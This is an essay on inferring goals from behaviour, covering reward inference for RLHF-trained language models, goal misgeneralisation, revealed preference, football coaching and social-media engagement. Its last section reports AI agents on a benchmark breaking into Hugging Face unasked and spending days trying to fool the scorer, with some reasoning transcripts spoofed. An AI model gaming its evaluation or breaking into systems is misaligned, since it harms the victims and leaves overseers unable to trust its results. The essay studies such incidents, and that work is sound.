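It is also doubtful how much of the accuracy came from the models' behaviour. Training reduced the larger model's rate of toxic text on a standard set of prompts only from 23.65 to 22.16 per cent, yet the reward inferred for this model was the more accurate of the two. The choice of examples may explain this. The researchers used only non-toxic text as good examples and only toxic text as bad ones, which already built in the answer that toxicity is what matters. Inferring a reward from such examples is closer to training a toxicity classifier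 than to discovering a goal from behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also studied cases in which the original RLHF had gone badly. In these cases, the inferred reward for the smaller model was right for 50 per cent of sentences, no better than chance. They suggest using such results to detect faulty training. But a low score could mean either that the model never came to pursue the training reward or that it pursued it too badly for the method to recognise, and comparing the inferred reward with the training reward doesn't show which.

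Even when training went well, several rewards fitted about equally well. The researchers saved the inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved rewards for the smaller model classified the sentences well but differed in size: some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because it reflects the range of human preferences and lets a developer choose the reward that suits the task. That seems wrong if the aim is to find out what the model learnt. The model was trained on one reward, so the differences among the eight candidates reflect only the observer's uncertainty, and she would be adding her own preferences if she chose the one she liked best.

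The inferred rewards did work as training rewards. When the researchers used one to train the smaller model from its original state, the rate of toxic text fell from 12.38 to 6.15 per cent. With the original reward, it fell to 6.71 per cent. The two rewards also gave nearly the same result for the larger model.

### Uncertainty that shrinks too easily

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards, rather than a single reward, for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compare a completion from the trained model with one from the original. They model the probability that the trained model's completion is better in the same way as T-REX does for ranked demonstrations. They start with a wide normal distribution over the reward weights and update it in five rounds,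 each using a fifth of the data.

For a 1-billion-parameter model trained to avoid toxic text, the distribution narrowed with every round, and the inferred reward became more accurate. Bou and colleagues also tested the method on models trained to be helpful, where accuracy was lower. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 72.9 per cent of pairs.

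Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the average after one round, the model learnt to produce repetitive or broken text that avoided toxic words but made little sense. With the averages from later rounds, it stayed on topic and toxic text fell about as much as under the true reward. A reward can therefore describe an expert's behaviour fairly well and still produce bad behaviour when a learner maximises it. The team attributes the improvement to reduced ambiguity, but the later rewards also drew on more data and were more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity.

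A narrower distribution is not in itself good evidence that the ambiguity has gone. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues use an approximation in which the weights are independent of one another. The courier shows what this can do. On weekdays, with β = 1, the choices determined only that w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, where w₁ is the weight on a saved minute and w₂ the weight on an avoided traffic light. Suppose the observer starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and watches 500 weekday mornings. Her remaining uncertainty would then be roughly as follows:

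| | Standard deviation of w₁ | Standard deviation of w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Approximation with independent weights | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exact calculation allows for every pair of weights along the line, so each weight remains very uncertain. The approximation can't represent a sloping line, and its closest fit is a small blob around one point on the line, which makes both weights look well determined. If the observer starts the next round from this blob, she carries the false certainty forward.

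Bou and colleagues report that updating in rounds gave a far narrower distribution than a single round, with similar accuracy. An exact calculation gives the same result whether or not the data is divided into rounds, so if both versions used the same data, the extra certainty must have come from the approximation or from how well the software fitted it.

Uncertainty about a text's reward also rose with how unusual the text was, with a correlation of 0.989. This is useful as a warning, but it follows largely from the mathematics. When the reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, texts with extreme features get uncertain rewards, whether or not the inferred weights are right.

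In both studies, the researchers already knew what kind of goal to look for. They chose prompts related to toxicity or helpfulness and had the original model for comparison. An auditor who did not know what a company had trained its model to do would first have to decide which behaviour to examine.

### When the training reward fits two goals

Checking an inference against the training reward also assumes that the model learnt to pursue that reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, was an early study of how this assumption can fail. They trained agents on Procgen, a collection of automatically generated games designed to teach robust skills, and then changed the games slightly. The agents remained capable but pursued something other than the intended goal. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*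 (2024), this happens only if the training environments were too similar to one another, or if some other goal coincided with the intended one during training but differed from it afterwards.

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to reach the office in towns where the office is always the tallest building. In those towns, a robot that heads for the office behaves the same as one that heads for the tallest building. In a new town with a taller hotel, the second robot will drive skilfully to the hotel. An observer who takes the training reward as the robot's goal would call this a mistake. If she instead infers from its driving that its goal is to reach the tallest building, her inference disagrees with the training reward but may be right about the robot.

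*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the robot gets lost. A better map would help a lost robot, but a robot with the wrong goal would only use it to reach the hotel sooner. InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, and the paper reports a conjecture that it did so because it had learnt the wrong goal from a reasonable reward.

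However, skilful driving doesn't prove that the robot has the wrong goal. It may be trying to reach the office but believe that offices are always the tallest buildings. If the robot can use addresses, the observer could give it the correct one and see whether it changes course, which is the same test as giving the courier an accurate traffic report.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why training can leave a robot with the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the office, which is the tallest building in all but one of 1,000 training towns. A robot that always heads for the tallest building earns 0.999 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the maximum may stop there. But its regret in the exceptional town is 1, so training that minimises the largest regret would rule it out. The paper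 proves that approximate training on average reward permits goal misgeneralisation, whereas approximate training on minimax expected regret does not. In grid experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the minimax policy.

An observer of the finished robot faces the same difficulty. If she watches it in 1,000 random towns from the same collection, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none has a taller building. She will learn more by finding or building a town that has one than by watching more ordinary trips.

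The toxicity experiments mostly lack a test of this kind. A language model that avoids toxic meaning and one that avoids certain words would respond similarly to most of the prompts. An observer could try to tell them apart by asking for a complaint to an employer that quotes a colleague's insult. A model that avoids only the meaning could quote the insult, while a model that avoids the words would leave it out.

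## Choices observed outside the laboratory

Nobody assigns goals to people who are shopping, coaching a football team or scrolling through social media, so an observer has no known reward to check her inferences against. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another, they conclude that he prefers the one he bought.

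### Testing a shopper for consistency

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and he buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses.

| | Cost of 2 loaves and 4 cheeses | Cost of 4 loaves and 2 cheeses |
|---|---|---|
| First week, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Second week, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

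He paid 10 for each basket in a week when the other cost 8, so each week's choice implies that he prefers the basket he rejected in the other week. If he always prefers more food, he can't be indifferent between them either, because he could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the remaining 2 on more of both foods.

Longer chains of purchases can conflict in the same way. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) describe the general test in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A purchase shows that the shopper likes the chosen basket at least as much as any other that cost no more at the time, and strictly more than any that cost less. The record fails the test if these comparisons form a loop that includes at least one strict preference.

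The assumption that the consumer prefers having more is essential. Without it, he might be indifferent between all baskets, which would be consistent with any record of purchases, just as a zero reward is consistent with any policy.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that every record without such a loop fits some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good. A computer can check a record by looking for a utility u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t,

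u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

Here λ_t is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to him at the time. For the two weeks above, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Some records would pass a consistency test whatever the shopper bought. If his income doubles from the first week to the second while prices stay the same, and he spends all of it each week, he couldn't have afforded the second basket in the first week, so his choices can't conflict.

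Passing also doesn't show that his choices serve his aims. Suppose he instead buys food and a useless remedy, which he buys only to prevent colds, and always spends half of his 10 on each. At prices (1, 2) he buys 5 units of food and 2.5 of the remedy, and at prices (2, 1) he buys 2.5 and 5. Each basket would have cost 12.5 in the other week, more than his 10, so he passes. He would pass at any other prices too, even though he wastes half his money.

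Failing the test also doesn't show that the shopper made a mistake. In the second week, the shopper who bought bread and cheese may have had a guest who loves bread.

### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Real purchase records often fail the test for consistent choice, so economists measure how far they are from passing. The most common measure, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024), is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It is calculated by comparing each purchase only with baskets that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which the shopper's choices do not conflict.

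In the bread and cheese example, the conflict remains at e = 0.9, because 9 is still more than 8. At e = 0.8 the limit is exactly 8, so each purchase implies only that the chosen basket was at least as good as the other, and the shopper could be indifferent. The index is therefore 0.8.

Whichever basket the consumer likes better, in one of the two weeks he paid 10 for the other one when he could have done at least as well for 8. Many economists would say that he wastes 20 per cent of his income, but Echenique (2021) objects to this description in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. This argument shows a loss of 20 per cent in only one of the two weeks. In one of Echenique's examples, the index is also 0.8, but the consumer could have bought the same two baskets for 35 per cent less by buying each at the prices he faced when he bought the other.

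The index also does not measure how often a person's choices conflict. Echenique describes two consumers who each have two sets of tastes. One uses the second set in one period out of ten and the other in every other period, yet both score 0.8.

Polisson and Quah more carefully interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that, under some utility function, the shopper never spends more than 25 per cent above what he needed to reach the same satisfaction (10 instead of 8). Kim and colleagues also bound how much reward an expert loses, but they assume an upper limit on the loss, while the index gives the smallest loss that could explain the record. The true loss can be much larger, as it is for the buyer of the useless remedy, who has a perfect index of 1.

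### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even a perfectly rational person's choices don't reveal what makes that person better off. Suppose a woman shares her lunch whenever a colleague is hungry. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because refusing would make her feel guilty. In the second case, she would be happier if she never had the opportunity to share. Because she shares in both cases, an economist can't tell from her choices alone whether the opportunity is good for her, and has to make an assumption about why she shares.

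Since economists have to make such assumptions anyway, Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) proposes replacing the assumption that people never err with weaker ones. The economist first finds choices where the person's goal is obvious, usually bets for money, and uses them to infer the person's beliefs. She then compares those beliefs with the facts. If they are wrong, she looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret choices where the goal is less obvious.

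One example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. After three heads, a man prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. He chooses the bet with more money on tails even though its two payoffs add up to $205, compared with $210 for the other. If he cares only about the average payment, he must think that the probability of tails is above 35/65, or about 54 per cent. After three tails, he accepts a lower total for more money on heads, and when he has seen no flips, he chooses the bet with the higher total.

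He then chooses between two bets on the next coin flip. The first gives him 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails, and the second gives him 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three heads, he prefers the first bet, but when he has seen no flips, he always prefers five pieces of fruit to four. Someone who assumed that his beliefs were correct would struggle to explain why he sometimes wants less fruit. Once the economist knows about his gambler's fallacy, she can infer that he likes oranges more than apples, because he gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the outcome he thinks is more likely.

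An observer could do the same with the courier. She offers a choice between €10 if route A is faster that morning and €12 if route B is, and the courier bets on A. If the courier prefers more money to less, this implies a belief that A is faster on more than half of mornings. If the observer's timings show that A is faster on only 40 per cent of mornings, that belief is mistaken, and the courier's trips by A no longer suggest a liking for A itself. Reddy and colleagues also inferred beliefs first and then goals in their two-step method.

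The method assumes a euro is worth the same to the courier whichever route is faster. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this kind of assumption fails when people already have a stake in the outcome. For example, an investor who owns shares is poorer after a crash, and so may value money more then. If he bets on a crash, it may be because he expects one or because he wants insurance.

The gambler could also be making no mistake and simply enjoy betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject such explanations because each new choice needs its own, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts choices in advance. This is an appeal to simplicity, which did little to help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. It works better here because the assumption about money has already ruled out many of the alternatives.

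Data from outside the laboratory often lack the bets needed to distinguish people's preferences from their mistaken beliefs. Some small investors trade so often that fees greatly reduce their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly expect each new share to do better than the last. Bets on the shares they had just bought would help separate these explanations, but Kőszegi and Rabin note that the existing data contain none.

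Sometimes it is clear that someone made a mistake but not why. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose this now if she could. During labour, she asks for one. Perhaps she had failed to imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or perhaps she still wants a natural birth on reflection but can't carry it through, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Because both explanations fit her behaviour, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour about which they make different predictions.

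Another approach is to ask people to judge their own inconsistencies. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The same people then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many revised the choices and kept the rules, which suggests that the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. But this method can find only mistakes that break a rule, so it can't help with the buyer of the cold remedy, whose choices are consistent.

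### Respecting choices that conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines what is better for someone directly in terms of their choices, without trying to find the preferences behind their mistakes. Option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses y when x is available, the economist can't rank the two.

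This ranking can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each is worse than another available option. But the person has to choose one. The argument requires the economist to know what people choose from larger sets as well as from pairs.

The courier takes both routes, so the ranking does not order them. Bernheim and Rangel identify two problems with ranking options by how often they are chosen, which would favour A here (73 days against 27 for B). There are many ways to count how often someone chooses an option, and the rare choices may be the good ones. For example, the courier may have taken B on exactly the mornings when accurate traffic information was available.

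Bernheim and Rangel let the economist exclude choices made by someone who misunderstood the available options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some are injured or killed. Their choice to step out is poor evidence about what they want, because they hadn't noticed the traffic coming from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would identify such cases using evidence other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew or a brain scan. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under such a misunderstanding and that conflicts with the person's other choices.

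Suppose the courier takes B whenever the radio is off and A whenever a false traffic report is on. If the economist excludes the mornings with the report, B is unambiguously better. But if the radio is on every morning, she has no choices left to use. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that in extreme cases she could substitute the choices of similar people who don't have the problem, such as a colleague without a radio. If she doesn't know that the report is false, she will exclude nothing and conclude that A is unambiguously better, because the courier always takes it.

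Both approaches rest on normative assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin need some choices in which the goal is obvious, and a theory of the mistake that also applies to other choices. Bernheim and Rangel need to decide which choices count and which features of a situation are part of the options. If "A with the radio on" and "A with the radio off" are different options, the courier's choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel assume less about the courier's mind, but they leave more questions unanswered.

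It doesn't settle the case of the woman in labour, for example. Her early and late choices conflict, and she misunderstood her options on only one of the two theories. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help much, because her answer may depend on when she gives it.

### Football coaches on fourth down

A team in American football has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and it gets four more if it succeeds. On the fourth down, a coach usually has the team kick the ball, either far down the field or at the goal for three points. He can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining distance, but if the attempt fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ended.

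In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) used play-by-play records of professional football games to estimate the average payoff from each choice. The value of having the ball in one position depends on what is likely to happen next, so he used dynamic programming to work out the values of all the positions together. Teams systematically departed from the choices that would maximise their chances of winning.

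According to *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, Romer's analysis implied that football teams kicked too often on fourth down. A team at midfield should, on average, try for a first down if it needs five yards or less. Even on its own 10-yard line, 90 yards from the end zone, it should try if it needs three yards or less. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked.

Football seems a good place to infer a goal from choices, since teams are supposed to want to win. But several kinds of coach would kick too often. To see how hard they are to tell apart, suppose that kicking is worth 0 points on average, a successful attempt is worth 2.5 and a failed one −1.5. A coach who maximises points should go for it when the chance of success is at least 37.5 per cent. The table compares him with three others, and also shows what they would do if success were worth 5 and failure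 −1:

| Coach | Lowest chance at which he goes for it (+2.5 or −1.5) | Lowest chance at which he goes for it (+5 or −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises points | 37.5% | 17% |
| Thinks his chances are a quarter lower than they are | 50% | 22% |
| Dislikes a lost point 1.67 times as much as he likes a gained one | 50% | 25% |
| Suffers blame worth one point whenever an attempt fails | 50% | 29% |

At the first stakes, the mistaken coach, the cautious coach and the coach who fears blame make the same decisions, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching more games with those stakes. The observer can tell them apart by watching games with different stakes, but only if each coach's bias has a simple, fixed form and the observer can estimate the chance of success to within a few percentage points.

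An observer can't easily tell whether a football coach who kicks on fourth down is making a mistake. Coaches presumably go for it when they like their chances, so the attempts on record may not show how going for it would have turned out when they kicked. A coach may also know that a player is injured or that the wind has changed. Romer estimated average payoffs, and kicking can be right in a particular game even if it is wrong on average.

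Sandholtz and colleagues, in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), infer coaches' attitudes to risk from these decisions. Such an inference has to attribute the kicking to caution. At the first stakes, the coach who underestimates his chances would appear to dislike a lost point 1.67 times as much as he likes a gained one, and the fit would be perfect. The inferred attitude still usefully summarises what coaches do, but it can't show that they are cautious people.

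Romer, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006), gives three reasons to doubt that coaches are simply ignorant: the decisions are comparatively simple, the coaches are extremely well paid, and they have unusually good opportunities to learn from one another. He raises the possibility that they care about more than winning and losing.

Fear of blame would be one such concern, and it should depend on how secure the coach's job is. Sandholtz and colleagues cite a study of fourth-down decisions by college football coaches on the "hot seat", meaning those in danger of dismissal. The direction of the effect isn't obvious, because a coach who expects to lose his job anyway may have little left to fear from a failed attempt.

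Another test is whether coaches change their decisions when the analysis is available to them. Romer's paper was online for years before its publication, and ESPN wrote that professional football found it easier to resist the idea than to rethink its old ones. The New York Times later published fourth-down recommendations during games. Yet *What was lost?*, a study from the second half of the 2010s, reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions after Romer's paper. This counts against the theory that coaches lacked only information, but it doesn't rule out false beliefs, since they could have read the analysis and thought it wrong.

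Coaches have become bolder since then, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Once commentators accept the statistics, a coach has better information about his chances, and he is also more likely to be criticised for kicking. Each change would make him go for it more often.

A team owner needs to know which explanation is right. If the coach underestimates his chances, the owner should show him more accurate figures. If the coach fears for his job, he may be pursuing his own goal competently, and the owner would do better to promise not to fire him for a failed attempt.

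### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms infer what people want on a much larger scale. They observe clicks, likes and time spent, which they call engagement, and rank posts to increase it. This ranking would serve users well if they always chose what was best for them.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that wants to make its users better off but sees only their engagement. The users' choices in the moment can conflict with what they actually want, so they can spend a long time on the platform and get very little out of it.

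A small example shows how. Suppose the first post a user reads in each session is worth 3 to her, and every further post costs her 0.5 on reflection because she has better things to do. After each post, an impulse keeps her reading with probability p, so she reads p/(1 − p) further posts on average. As the platform makes its posts harder to resist, p rises:

| p | Posts per session | Value of the session to her |
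|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10, if she still opened the app | −1.5 |

Engagement rises while the value falls. When p passes 6/7, or about 0.86, the average session has negative value, and a user who realises this deletes the app. In the full model, changes to a platform also steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. A platform that measured only engagement would see only improvement until then.

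If the platform made the later posts more useful, she might read more of them and be better off. Kleinberg and colleagues work out when more engagement leaves her better or worse off, which depends on the kinds of content the platform can offer. The number of posts she reads is therefore not enough to show whether a change has helped her. Her decision to open the app is better evidence because she makes it before the impulse takes over, though she may also open it out of habit.

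The model takes the user's considered view to be what she really wants. The obvious way for a real platform to learn that view is to ask. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They used users' own judgements to compare the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those the users would have seen in reverse chronological order.

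The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets it selected to those in the chronological feed. The algorithm is meant to pick out what each user wants to see, so doing no better than chronological order is a poor result. But this finding covers only political tweets, so it doesn't show that users would prefer the chronological feed for everything.

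One could reply that people's reports of their own preferences can be as biased as their clicks. A user may tell researchers that she dislikes angry tweets because it sounds better than admitting that she enjoys them. She may also say truthfully that a tweet made her feel worse and still be glad she read it, as people often are with bad news.

Milli and colleagues' audit partly supports this reply. They also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may also have reinforced content that agreed with users' views. People may want to hear mostly from those who agree with them, or they may not notice how much they avoid everyone else. Their answers about single tweets don't show which, because nobody asked them to judge the selection as a whole.

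The conflict between engagement and stated preference has the same structure as the birth example. If a user says in the morning that she wants less political argument and then reads it all evening, she may lack self-control, in which case the platform should go by what she said, or she may not have foreseen how interesting the argument would be, in which case it should go by what she reads. Milli and colleagues conclude that ranking should balance the two kinds of evidence. This seems reasonable, but the right balance depends on how often each explanation is true, which can't be determined from either kind of evidence alone. A platform could learn more by letting users set a limit on political posts and seeing whether they keep it after trying both feeds for a few weeks.

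### Two motives for one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to OpenAI's first account, the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions.

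METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted. They concluded that the agents had mainly been pursuing a different goal. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer, the program that marks their work, to accept the cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, on this account, the agents broke in to learn how the scorer worked.

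The same break-in could have come from an agent that wanted the solutions or from one that wanted to understand the scorer. The motive matters for prevention, because better protection for the solutions would do little to stop an agent that already had a way to cheat and only needed to get it past the scorer.

The investigators could infer more about the agents' motives than the break-in alone would allow, because they also had the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another. An agent that spends days discussing how to fool a scorer is more likely to be interested in the scorer than in an answer key. The agents also wrote the messages for each other, not for an investigator, so they had one less reason to misstate their motives.

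Agents can write misleading accounts of their reasoning. Noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore less conclusive than reading the code of a simple poker program that computes its chance of winning, because the text may not match the process that produced the action.

The Decoder reports that, before these findings came out, METR had called on AI companies to record such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. Developers have an advantage over anyone studying shoppers or coaches, because they can change the training, run the agents again in a secure copy of the same situation, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected if the proposed motive is correct.
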